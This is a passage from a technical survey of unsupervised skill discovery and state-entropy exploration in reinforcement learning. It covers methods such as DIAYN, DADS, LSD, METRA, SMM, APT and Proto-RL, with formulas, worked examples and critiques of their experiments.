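Rewarding every state gives the agent much more feedback than a single reward at the end. The fixed prior prevents what Eysenbach and colleagues call the Matthew effect, in which skills that are already easier to recognise get more practice and pull further ahead. If the prior is learned instead, the best one makes p(z) proportional to the exponential of the average of log q(z|s), so the agent runs a skill that the discriminator recognises with 80 per cent confidence twice as often as one it recognises with 40 per cent. In tests with 50 skills, learning the prior cut the effective number of skills, e^H[Z], by about a factor of ten.

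The comparison isolates the effect of the prior, because the team built its version of VIC by adding a learned prior to DIAYN. The comparison is a weaker criticism of VIC as first tested, since the 30-option grid already used a fixed prior. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, treat a fixed prior as VIC's standard form. However, *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) points out that a fixed prior can't guide the agent in combining skills, because it doesn't depend on the agent's state and isn't learned.

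Achiam and colleagues also introduced VALOR, whose discriminator takes a whole trajectory as input and can therefore distinguish skills that visit the same states in different orders.

### What the simulated robots learned

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on three standard simulated robots. Half cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, flip and fall over. Hopper, which has one leg, learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. Ant, which has four legs, learned to jump and walk along many curves.

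*Diversity Is All You Need* then scored each skill on the robot's usual task, moving forwards quickly. Some hopper and half cheetah skills scored well, although the agent had never received the task reward. No ant skill ran straight ahead or scored above 1,000. An untrained ant gets roughly that score for doing nothing, because the task gives a bonus for staying upright. The ant can move in any direction across the floor, while the other two robots can only go forwards or backwards, so a random assortment of distinct ant skills is much less likely to include running straight ahead.

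### Reusing the skills

To test whether the skills speed up later learning, the researchers picked the one with the highest task reward and started further training from its network weights. On all three robots, this agent learned the task faster than one that started from random weights. However, the plot leaves out the pretraining steps, so it doesn't show that DIAYN reduces the total practice needed for a single task. The researchers assumed that practice without a task reward didn't need to be counted, or that many later tasks would benefit from the same pretraining. This makes sense if the reward is hard to obtain, for example because a person has to judge each attempt. Choosing the best skill also uses the task reward, although much less than training does.

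Two harder tasks required several skills in sequence. Half cheetah had to jump over boxes 25 centimetres high and 3 metres apart. Ant had to visit the corners of a 4-metre square in order and earned a reward of 1 at each of five waypoints. A meta-controller learned which skill to run next, choosing every 10 steps for half cheetah and every 100 for ant. It outperformed two standard algorithms and an exploration bonus called VIME. None of those three methods had a hierarchy, so some of the advantage may have come from making decisions less often rather than from the skills themselves.

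On the waypoint task, performance improved when the discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass. A discriminator that receives all 111 measurements of the ant's body can distinguish skills by the angle of a leg. With only the centre of mass, it can distinguish them only if they move the body differently. This helps with navigation, but the designers had to know that the task would require it, much as h-DQN's designers knew that ladders and keys would matter.

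DIAYN can also imitate a demonstration that consists only of states. It picks the skill that the discriminator considers most likely to have produced them:

ẑ = arg max q(z|s₁) × q(z|s₂) × … × q(z|s_N)

The half cheetah imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand. The method can only choose among skills it has already learned, and presumably none was close enough. In a larger test with 600 demonstrations, DIAYN followed the demonstrated paths more closely than variants with fewer skills, less randomness or a learned prior. Those demonstrations came from another training run of the same algorithm, so they showed the kind of behaviour that DIAYN tends to discover.

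Achiam and colleagues found less benefit from pretraining. They used a particularly good set of VALOR skills as the lower level of a hierarchy in an ant maze. The skills worked better than a random network, but no better than a lower level that learned from scratch in the maze. On a complex simulated humanoid, the discovery methods found no natural walking or crawling.

### DADS: skills with predictable effects

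To combine skills, a planner needs to know what each will do. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, made this part of the reward. Their method, DADS, maximises

I(s′;z|s) = H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,z)

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. The first term is high when different skills lead to different next states, and the second is low when the result of each skill is predictable. In place of a discriminator, DADS trains a model q(s′|s,z) that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward compares the model's prediction for the current skill with its average over L randomly chosen skills:

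r = log q(s′|s,z) − log [(1/L) Σ q(s′|s,zᵢ)]

Suppose the average is over all four skills, including the current one. If the model gives the observed next state a probability of 0.8 under the current skill and 0.05 under each of the others, the average is 0.2375 and the reward is 1.21. If all four probabilities are equal, the reward is 0.

DIAYN rewards the half cheetah for flipping if that makes the skill recognisable, whereas DADS discourages flipping because the landing is hard to predict. In DADS, the skill variable z can also be a list of continuous numbers instead of a choice from a fixed set. For the ant, the direction of travel changed smoothly with these numbers, which gave the agent a whole range of directions.

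Given a task, a planner uses the model to simulate sequences of skills and scores the predicted states with the task's reward function. It runs the first skill of the best plan for several steps and then plans again. Neither the policy nor the model needs further training, so the method is zero-shot. However, the planner needs a reward formula it can apply to predicted states, not just a score received after acting.

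Sharma and colleagues tested this on the ant with goals up to 15 metres away along each axis. The DADS planner got closer to the goals than a strong model-based method that planned individual actions, even when that method had trained on the test goal. When the reward was sparse, given only for arriving, an agent trained directly to reach goals could not navigate. For goals up to about 20 metres away, the DADS planner did about as well with the sparse reward as with a dense one.

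They also trained the same kind of meta-controller on skills from DIAYN and DADS. It learned to reach goals with the DADS skills but not with the DIAYN ones, whose effects were hard to rely on because the same skill carried ant along very different paths on different runs. DIAYN's success on the waypoint task does not necessarily contradict this, because those waypoints were only a few metres apart and small errors matter more on a longer route. The two experiments also differed in how long each skill ran. For both methods, the researchers had restricted the network that distinguishes or predicts the skills to ant's position on the floor, so these results also depend on knowing that the later tasks involve navigation.

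The original DADS needed too much practice for a real robot. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) changed the method so that it could learn from stored experience. Stored rewards go out of date because they depend on a model that keeps changing, so the new version recalculates them with the latest model. It also gives more weight to old actions that the current policy would still choose. In simulation, it needed as little as a quarter of the practice that the original did.

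The team then trained D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, without a task reward or demonstrations. It learned several gaits and directions of movement, and a planner combined them to reach goals without further training. This is stronger evidence of reuse than faster learning in simulation, because the skills worked on physical hardware. But the later task was still navigation, and the designers had again configured the method to find skills that change the robot's position.

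### UpSkill: different ways to answer a question

If a language model has settled on one way of answering, several attempts at a problem help little, since they tend to fail together. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, applied skill discovery to this problem. They put a strategy number z between 1 and 5 at the start of the prompt and reward answers that depend on it. A token is a word or part of a word. For the answer y₁, y₂, … to question x, the added reward is

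r = Σ log [p(yₜ|x,z,earlier tokens) / average over z′ of p(yₜ|x,z′,earlier tokens)]

A token contributes a positive amount when it is more likely under the chosen strategy than under the average of all five. The full reward also includes a term for correctness and, in some experiments, a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In a small arithmetic test, the model received three digits and had to make one of them from the other two. Training on correctness alone gave a success rate of 79.3 per cent, whether the model had one attempt or five. UpSkill lowered the success rate for one attempt to 39.0 per cent but raised the chance that at least one of five would succeed to 89.7 per cent. Five independent attempts with a 39 per cent chance each would include a correct one about 92 per cent of the time, so variety alone could explain the gain, even if the strategies didn't specialise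 in different problems.

Shah and colleagues then trained three larger models on 2,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and tested them on 500 others. The changes in the chance that at least one of five answers was correct, relative to each original model, were:

| Model | Correctness reward only | Correctness and mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | +3.8% | +7.0% |
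| Llama 3.1-8B | +2.8% | +3.6% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.2% | −9.8% |

Qwen also improved by 5.2 per cent when trained on the mutual-information reward alone, without being given correct answers. Unlike in the arithmetic test, the gains came without a drop in the success rate of single attempts. A model can explain a word problem in many ways and still reach the same answer, whereas changing one symbol of a short sum usually makes it wrong.

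The evidence is mixed even for the two models that improved. The researchers reported only runs they judged successful, and runs with the new reward also needed a mutual-information reward well above zero. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the models trained with the new reward generally did no better than those trained without it, and the Llama version did substantially worse than the original model.

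Shah and colleagues also prove that higher mutual information guarantees a larger improvement over several attempts, but they assume that a strategy that changes the answers also changes the chance of success. A model can earn the reward by wording the same solution in five different ways, which would not help it solve more problems.

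## Why mutual-information skills can be static, and how METRA responds

A reward for recognisable skills has an upper limit. With 50 equally likely skills, the DIAYN reward is at most log 50, or about 3.91 per step. A simulated ant could reach this limit by walking to 50 places ten metres apart, or by standing still in 50 postures that differ by a centimetre, as long as the discriminator can distinguish the postures.

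### Small differences are enough

Mutual information does not depend on distance, so it would stay the same if every distance were multiplied by 100. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that the objective therefore has infinitely many best solutions. Training tends to find the easiest ones, which usually involve little movement. Static skills also have an advantage because a robot that barely moves behaves more predictably and its skills are easier to recognise.

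With continuous skill codes, DIAYN and DADS both learned to hold poses on the spot when trained on the ant without restricting the discriminator or the prediction model to the ant's position. On ant and half cheetah, the first and last states of an episode were closer together than under a random policy. In a task where half cheetah had to jump over hurdles, controllers built on DIAYN or DADS skills did worse the longer the skills were trained.

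The half cheetah in the original DIAYN experiments did learn to run and flip. DIAYN's objective allows large movements but doesn't reward them more than small ones, so the skills learned depend on the robot and the details of training.

### New states earn less

An agent may also fail to discover that distant states are just as good for its skills. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) calls this pessimistic exploration. As with VIC, the discriminator often predicts poorly in unfamiliar states, so the agent learns to avoid them, even if its skills would be easy to tell apart there. The discriminator then never gets the data it needs to improve.

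A discriminator is also unsure where skills overlap, but there the agent needs to change its behaviour, whereas a new state only needs more visits. Strouse and colleagues separate the two cases with a disagreement bonus, like the one used for curiosity but computed from several discriminators. They call it DISDAIN:

r = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. If one discriminator gives the first skill a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the bonus is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both discriminators give it 0.5 because the skills overlap, the bonus is 1 − 1 = 0.

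Strouse and colleagues report that DISDAIN increased the number of distinguishable skills more than standard novelty bonuses did, both in a four-room gridworld and across 57 Atari games. Their main measure is 2 to the power of the average reward in bits, so the gains mostly show that the method maximises its own objective better. They acknowledge that more skills are not obviously more useful. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) adds that the first skills to reach a new area use up the bonus there, so the others have no incentive to follow.

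*Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) shows that a better discriminator would not remove the problem. Even if the agent estimates every probability perfectly from its own experience, familiar states can earn a reward of up to log N for N skills (3.91 for 50 skills), while new states earn 0.

Two methods were tested in a maze where narrow gaps connect the rooms. One resembled DIAYN without the term that encourages random actions, and the other was a simplified DADS. Most skills from both methods only visited different parts of the first room. A network with random weights already reached about the same set of states, so training had sorted the agent's initial behaviour into skills without extending it.

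Their alternative, EDL, separates exploration from skill learning:

1. Collect states that the skills should cover, ideally spread evenly over everything the agent can reach.
2. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a code and reconstructs the state from it. This assigns each code z to a region of states.
3. Train the policy to visit the states that belong to its code, with the reward log q(s|z).

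The reward no longer changes with the agent's behaviour, so familiar states have no built-in advantage. EDL maximises the same mutual information as the other methods, but its skills covered the maze much better. The other methods therefore failed in the maze because of how they maximised the objective, not because of the objective itself.

The hard part of EDL is its first step, finding the states. In a small maze, the designers can supply them. On the ant, Park and colleagues used an exploration stage that rewards state entropy, and it covered less of the floor than their own method did.

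### Which tasks the skills can solve

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) examines which later tasks the learned skills could solve if exploration were perfect and training found the best possible skills. The analysis covers worlds with finite sets of states S and actions A, and tasks whose reward depends only on the state.

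Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state, with later time discounted. In a world with three states, a policy might be the point (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The points the agent can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its time share. For any task, some corner of the polytope therefore achieves the highest reward, and every corner is best for some task.

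The mutual information between skills and states can be written as

I(S;Z) = average over skills of D( ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s) )

where ρ(s|z) is the state distribution of skill z, ρ(s) is the average over all skills, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. To maximise it, an algorithm should use only the policies furthest from the average. These lie at corners, so every skill is the best policy for some task. This is a weak guarantee, because the task could be to hold an odd pose.

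The skills cover few of the polytope's corners. Except in special symmetrical cases, there are at most |S| distinct skills, while the polytope can have up to |A| to the power |S| corners. With ten states and two actions, that is at most ten skills for up to 1,024 corners. The limit arises because every skill must be equally far from the average distribution. Each extra skill adds a condition on that average, which has nothing left to adjust after |S| skills. Additional codes only produce duplicate skills. The best available skill will therefore often do worse on a new task than a policy trained on that task.

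Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a more favourable result. They define the cost of adapting from a starting distribution ρ to a task with reward r as

cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of [ regret(ρ*, r) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ) ]

Here ρ* is the state distribution after adaptation, and regret is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. The divergence penalises large changes from the starting distribution. If an adversary picks the reward that makes regret and divergence together as large as possible, the best starting distribution is the average state distribution of the mutual-information skills, because maximising mutual information also places this average as close as possible to the policy furthest from it. The agent can produce this distribution by running a randomly chosen skill.

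The proof unrealistically assumes that the agent can directly change how often it visits each state. A real agent changes the weights of a network and has to explore to find out how this affects which states it visits. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect pretraining to help somewhat, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning a network will be fast.

The theory also doesn't account for how far a skill moves the agent. It treats states as labels with no distances between them, so two leg angles can be as different as two ends of a field. To favor skills that travel far, a method needs some measure of distance.

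### LSD: rewarding distance

Park and colleagues start from VIC's objective. They use a network φ that turns each state into a point in the same space as the skill codes. In one common version, the discriminator expects the movement from the first state s₀ to the last state s_T to match the code z. Writing Δ for φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), its objective is

−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² + a term that doesn't depend on Δ

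The dot product Δ·z is large when the movement Δ is long and points in the direction of z. The second term penalises long movements, so the total is highest when Δ equals z.

Their method, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), drops the penalty. The network could then earn unlimited reward by inflating its outputs while the agent stood still, so LSD adds a constraint:

maximise E[ (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z ], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

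Two states cannot be further apart in the learned space than in the original measurements. If the measurements are in metres and z has length 1, moving one centimetre gives a reward of at most 0.01, while walking ten metres can give a reward of 10.

With LSD, the ant learned to travel in almost every direction without position as a special input. With 16 separate codes, it learned five ways of moving across the floor, six rotations, three poses and two flips. The simulated humanoid learned to walk or run in various directions.

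The codes also allow zero-shot control. To reach a goal g, the agent sets z to point from φ(s) to φ(g), and repeats this as it moves. Park and colleagues tested this part separately with a point that can move freely on a plane. They trained skills in episodes of ten steps and then set goals at random inside squares of increasing size. The shares of goals reached were:

| Largest goal coordinate | LSD | DIAYN | DIAYN with position hidden from the policy |
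|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

DIAYN's discriminator associates skill codes with places the agent has already visited, so it gives poor guidance beyond them. METRA rewards movement in a direction, which remains meaningful at any distance. The agent in the table is a point with no legs to coordinate, so the results show METRA's advantage in choosing skills but don't test how well it controls a body.

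LSD needs meaningful distances between measurements, which camera images don't provide. Switching off a lamp changes every pixel, while a robot crossing a large hall may change only a few.

### METRA: distance measured in time

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measure distance by the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This temporal distance is the same whether the agent observes the world through joint angles or a camera. The objective is

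maximise E[ Σ (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z ], subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

where s and s′ are any two neighbouring states, meaning that the agent can get from one to the other in a single step. If two states are ten steps apart, their points can be at most ten units apart, because each step on the shortest route adds at most one. The constraint on neighbours is therefore enough to limit every distance, and the algorithm never has to calculate a shortest route.

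METRA's reward for each step is (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. When these rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and leave (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, so the total depends only on the overall displacement. Suppose z has length 1 and a pose takes five steps to reach. The agent can earn at most 5 for reaching the pose and nothing for holding it, whereas DIAYN would continue to reward it with up to 3.91 per step for the same pose.

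In training, the agent runs a randomly chosen skill and stores the experience. The program adjusts φ to align movements with their codes, penalizing steps longer than one unit, and then trains the policy on the new reward. If φ describes the ant with only two numbers, it works best when they represent differences that take many steps to produce, such as position on the floor, rather than the angle of a leg.

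METRA replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. LSD is a version of the same objective with a different measure of distance.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots. The hardest tests used a four-legged robot and a humanoid that the agent saw only through 64-by-64-pixel images. METRA was the only method that learned to move these two robots around in varied ways. When a controller was trained to combine the fixed skills on later tasks, METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on all five tasks. METRA also did best on five goal-reaching tasks without further training.

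Methods that only explore, including ICM and RND, failed to cover the floor even with the ant's body measurements as input. The ant's joint angles can combine in so many ways that an agent can keep finding new states without going anywhere. These methods did much better in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm moves objects. The researchers gave METRA and the exploration methods equal computing time, but METRA makes few training updates per step of experience, so the results don't show that METRA would need less practice on a real robot.

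Temporal distance can also undervalue useful skills. Suppose a robot can drop from a ledge in two steps but needs a hundred to climb back. The distance in the learned space is the same in both directions and can't exceed the two steps of the drop, so the whole climb can earn a reward of at most 2. Park and colleagues suggested using a distance that can differ by direction, but did not test one.

### Does METRA still maximise mutual information?

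Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that METRA's success doesn't require the Wasserstein distance. "MISL" stands for mutual information skill learning. They compare METRA with a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions from one state to the next. With Δ now standing for φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is the average of

Δ·z − log( average over z′ of e^(Δ·z′) )

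where z is the skill that produced the step and the z′ are random skills. The first term aligns each step with its own skill, and the second separates it from the others. This is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from random ones. Zheng and colleagues show that METRA's limit on step length acts approximately like the second term when φ is trained.

They base this on the observation that METRA enforces its limit on average, not for each pair of neighbouring states. After long training on the ant, the average squared step length was 0.988, but individual steps varied. Their analysis leaves out that METRA's published algorithm caps the credit for each short step at 0.001, so short steps can do little to offset long ones.

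The policy's reward uses only the first term. Two opposite skills, z = 1 and z = −1, show why this matters. For a step of length d in the right direction, the two versions give:

| d | First term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.69 |

With both terms, the reward levels off at log 2, the usual ceiling for two skills. With the first alone, it keeps growing.

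Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which trains φ directly on the contrastive bound and rewards the policy with only the first term. Across six environments, CSF performed about as well as METRA, with each ahead on some tasks. METRA's ant also covered about as much of the floor when φ was trained on the contrastive bound instead. But when they rewarded CSF's policy with both terms, it failed to discover skills.

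These experiments support their claim that mutual information is enough to explain how METRA learns φ. They also support the earlier criticism, since a policy rewarded for mutual information alone still failed. Zheng and colleagues describe METRA's policy objective as mutual information plus an exploration term. Under both explanations, the reward has to keep increasing with movement. CSF also depended on comparing skills with the difference φ(s′) − φ(s), and other ways of combining the same inputs performed terribly, so the form of the reward seems to matter more than the theory behind it.

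### What the designers still supply

None of these methods uses a task reward to learn skills, but their designers still influence which differences the agents learn to produce, for example by restricting DIAYN's discriminator to position. LSD avoids that restriction on the walking robots, but it first rescales each measurement using 10,000 runs of a random policy, and the scale affects which movements count as large. In the robot-arm tests, LSD's skills depend only on the object's state, a design choice that directs learning toward moving the object.

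EDL lets a designer choose the states directly, for example from recorded experience. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) has the agent imitate unlabeled example motions, while a skill reward based on a discriminator encourages each code to produce a different one. The examples narrow the search to movements someone thought worth recording, but exploration is still a problem. Early in training, different codes produce similar movements, so the discriminator can't learn to separate them and the skill reward doesn't guide the policy. The method uses the DISDAIN bonus to break this loop.

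METRA needs neither example motions nor a restriction to position. However, its image-based walking tests used a coloured floor so that the agent could tell where it was. On a plain floor, two distant places could look identical, and the agent would then be unable to tell from the images that it had travelled between them.

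## Maximising the entropy of visited states

METRA rewards an agent for travelling a long way in the direction given by its skill code. A simpler approach drops the skill codes and rewards the agent for high state entropy, which means spreading its visits evenly over the states it can reach. If the agent learns to visit all of these states, it will also visit the ones that a later task rewards.

### Random actions and even coverage

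Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm in DIAYN, favours random actions, but these don't spread an agent out across states. Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor with 64 cells and flips a coin to choose each move. Its actions have the highest possible entropy, 1 bit each. After 63 moves it is still only about six cells from the start on average, and it takes about 4,000 moves on average to reach the far end. An agent that always moves right has an action entropy of 0, but it visits every cell once in 63 moves. The entropy of its visited states is log₂ 64 = 6 bits, the maximum.

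If d(s) is the share of time an agent spends in state s, the state entropy is the average of −log₂ d(s). Two agents in a world with four states might compare like this:

| Share of time in A, B, C, D | −log₂ d(s) in each state | State entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 bits |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.51, 3.32, 3.32, 3.32 | 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 3.32 = 1.36 bits |

### A reward that depends on the policy

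The second agent could use −log₂ d(s) as a reward, earning 0.51 in A and 3.32 elsewhere. If these rewards stayed fixed, it could do no better than move to B and stay there, which would give a state entropy of 0. The reward for a state therefore has to fall as the agent visits it more, whereas an ordinary reward doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues also point out in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) that any fixed reward has a best policy that never acts randomly. Such a policy often can't cover a world evenly.

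Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, turn the problem into a series of ordinary ones. Their algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Estimate how often the current collection visits each state.
3. Give each state a fixed reward, roughly −log d(s), which is high where visits are rare.
4. Train a new policy on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method.
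5. Add the new policy to the collection with a small weight, and return to step 2.

The agent draws one policy from the collection at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Averaging the policies' action probabilities instead can lower the entropy. Suppose the agent makes two turns and ends in one of three places. Two policies each reach every place a third of the time, but one usually turns left first and the other usually turns right first. A policy that averages their action probabilities can reach each outer place 3/8 of the time and the middle one only 1/4 of the time. Drawing one policy per episode keeps each place at a third.

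Hazan and colleagues prove that the collection's entropy comes within any chosen margin of the maximum if steps 2 and 4 are accurate enough. For 100 states and a margin of 0.1 nats, their worst-case bound on the number of rounds is about 25 million, and each round trains a new policy. In their small experiments, a few rounds were enough to reach most of the accessible states. The guarantee no longer holds with neural networks, because step 4 may not find a nearly optimal policy.

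*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) introduces EVE, which uses eigenvectors to calculate a policy with high long-run state entropy, without repeatedly running policies to estimate which states they visit. EVE performed competitively with methods that do run their policies, but only in deterministic gridworlds. It therefore makes the objective easier to optimise, but the results do not show that the objective suits harder problems.

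### State marginal matching

Even coverage isn't always desirable. A robot arm has little reason to spend as much time with an object on the floor as with the object on the table. Lee and colleagues therefore let the designer choose a target distribution p*(s), and reward the agent with

r(s) = log p*(s) − log q(s)

where q is a model of how often the agent visits each state. If the target share of a state is 0.25 and the agent spends 0.1 of its time there, the reward is 0.92. If it spends 0.7 of its time there, the reward is −1.03. With an even target, the method, called state marginal matching (SMM), maximises state entropy.

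The policy and the model can oscillate, each changing in response to the other. In a gridworld, the agent moved to the left half, the model came to assign high probability to that half, and the agent then moved to the right half and back again. Lee and colleagues prevent this by fitting the model to experience from all past policies and keeping those policies as the final result. As in Hazan's method, the agent samples one of them for each episode.

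They argue that curiosity has a related weakness, since in a predictable environment ICM's final policy gets no reward for exploring once prediction error vanishes.

A simulated robot arm explored without goals, then had to move a block to hidden ones. SMM's success rate was 20 per cent higher than that of ICM, the next best method, and it reached ICM's performance in a quarter as many episodes. Without averaging over past policies, SMM did only about as well as ICM, so much of its advantage came from the averaging rather than the reward formula. SMM's target distribution also included useful prior knowledge, such as that the arm should stay near the block, although the other methods received the same information as an extrinsic reward.

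### APT: entropy without counting

Counting visits fails with camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. APT (active pre-training), which Liu and Abbeel (2021) introduced in *Behavior From the Void*, measures distances instead. If an agent has often been somewhere, its stored observations from there lie close together, and observations from rarely visited places lie far from any others. For n observations with m features each, the estimate is

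H ≈ (m/n) Σ log Dᵢ + constant

where Dᵢ is the distance from observation i to its kth nearest neighbour. Doubling every distance raises the estimate by 1 bit per feature.

APT turns this into a reward for each new observation, using neighbours from a random batch of stored experience:

r = log(1 + average of Dᵐ over the k nearest neighbours)

With one feature, an observation whose three neighbours are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 receives a reward of log 1.2, or 0.18. If the distances are 4, 5 and 6, the reward is log 6, or 1.79.

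A network learns the features at the same time by contrastive learning. It learns to give similar features to two copies of the same image, each altered by small shifts and colour changes, and different features to other images.

Liu and Abbeel trained agents for 250 million steps on Atari games without the score, then gave them 100,000 steps with it, equivalent to just under two hours of play. They rescaled the results so that random play scores 0 and a human 100. Over 26 games, the results were:

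| Agent | Reward-free pretraining | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ, the algorithm APT builds on | No | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| SPR, a stronger algorithm | No | 41.5 | 70.4 |
| DIAYN with contrastive features | Yes | 1.8 | 28.4 |
| APT | Yes | 47.5 | 69.6 |

Pretraining clearly improved DrQ, but SPR did almost as well without any. The results varied widely between games. On Q*bert, APT scored 17,671, compared with 854 for DrQ and 13,455 for a human. On Asterix it scored 186, less than random play. On Private Eye, where rewards are sparse, it scored 96, a tiny fraction of the human score.

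On simulated walking and jumping robots, APT pretrained for 5 million steps and then beat DrQ on every task. The margin was especially large when the task reward was sparse. However, as in the DIAYN tests, neither comparison counts the pretraining steps.

### Proto-RL

APT's random batches can give misleading distances. If the agent has just discovered a room, one batch may contain no other observations from it, making the reward very large, while another may contain several, making the reward small. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) reduces this variation with 512 prototypes, learned reference points spread over the agent's experience. Its method, Proto-RL, draws the same number of candidate neighbours from around each prototype, so both new and familiar places have some. The reward is the distance to the kth nearest candidate.

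The network also learns its features differently, by training to predict from one image which prototypes the next image will be close to. When given a task, Proto-RL freezes the features and prototypes and adds the exploration reward, weighted by 0.2, to the task reward.

Yarats and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps without a task, then 500,000 with one. Proto-RL beat APT in all eight simulated control environments and ICM in seven. In six, it also beat DrQ, which trained on the task for all million steps. Because Proto-RL and DrQ took the same total number of steps, this comparison is better evidence for pretraining than the APT experiments. But part of the gain came from an exploration reward added during the task. Without it, Proto-RL did worse, most clearly on tasks with sparse rewards.

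### What counts as a different state

All these methods depend on how they divide the world into states. For the simulated ant, Hazan and colleagues reduced 29 measurements to seven: its position on the floor and five random combinations of the rest. Dividing these seven values into intervals gives 194 million cells. Each estimate used 100,000 steps, so the ant could visit at most about one in every 1,900 cells. The ant can keep earning reward for new postures without going far, as with ICM and RND. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* that pure exploration can lead to extremely dynamic movement instead of behaviour useful for later tasks.

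With images, which states count as new depends on the learned features. APT's median Atari score fell from 47.5 to 33.2 when a fixed random network supplied the features. But contrastive learning trains the network to ignore changes of colour, so an event that shows mainly as a change of colour may earn little reward.

An agent can also increase its state coverage by watching random noise. Suppose it can either watch a television that shows one of 256 random pictures or visit any of 16 empty rooms. If each picture counts as a separate state, there are 272 states, and an agent that visits them evenly spends 94 per cent of its time in front of the television.

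Randomness in how the agent moves is less of a problem. Lee and colleagues tested a gridworld with one cell where the agent's movement was unpredictable. SMM still covered the grid evenly, while ICM and other methods spent too much time in that cell. The unpredictable moves led only to ordinary cells, so they added no new states to visit.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that visiting states evenly can conflict with learning about the world. In its three-state example, the agent can either run a test that reveals a fact about how the world works or go to a state chosen at random. Under every policy that maximises state entropy, the agent takes the random option and stays where it lands, so it never learns the fact.

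They also prove that, if there are finitely many possible worlds, a reward for total information gained always favours a policy that gathers strictly better evidence. Both results are about optimal policies, and a real agent might run the test during training, before it has learned one.

### Memory and reusable behaviour

Hazan and colleagues show that an agent needs no memory to maximise state entropy, because there is always a policy that achieves the maximum and depends only on the current state. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) points out that this holds only for an average over many episodes. Suppose an agent starts between two rooms and has time for two room visits. Without memory, the best it can do is flip a coin each time it chooses a room. Over many episodes it visits both rooms equally often, so the entropy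 of its room visits across all episodes is 1 bit. But in half of the episodes it enters the same room twice, so the average entropy within an episode is only 0.5 bits. An agent that remembers where it has been can visit both rooms in every episode and achieve 1 bit each time.

This matters for a robot that gets only one attempt in a new building. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They suggest approximations, such as using a recurrent network or remembering only the last few states. In a three-state version of the two rooms, remembering two states is enough, but in RiverSwim any shorter memory performs worse than remembering the whole episode.

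Even perfect coverage doesn't give the agent a set of behaviours to choose from. APT trains one policy with no skill code, so there is no way to direct it back to a particular place. *APS* (2021) adds a code to APT for this reason, and Lee and colleagues describe a version of SMM with several policies and a discriminator like DIAYN's. Without codes, an agent learning a later task can reuse only the weights or the data.

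The weights can help a lot. When Liu and Abbeel kept APT's learned features but reset the layers that choose and evaluate actions, its score on Q*bert fell from 17,671 to 2,138, so the agent had learned more than how to interpret the screen. The benefit depends on the task, though, and many entropy methods did poorly in Keller and colleagues' Craftax tests.

The data an agent collects during training can be useful even if its final policy explores badly. Lee and colleagues note that an agent whose policy keeps alternating between two halves of a world still stores experience from both. Another agent can learn from this experience, for example by using it as the initial set of states for EDL.

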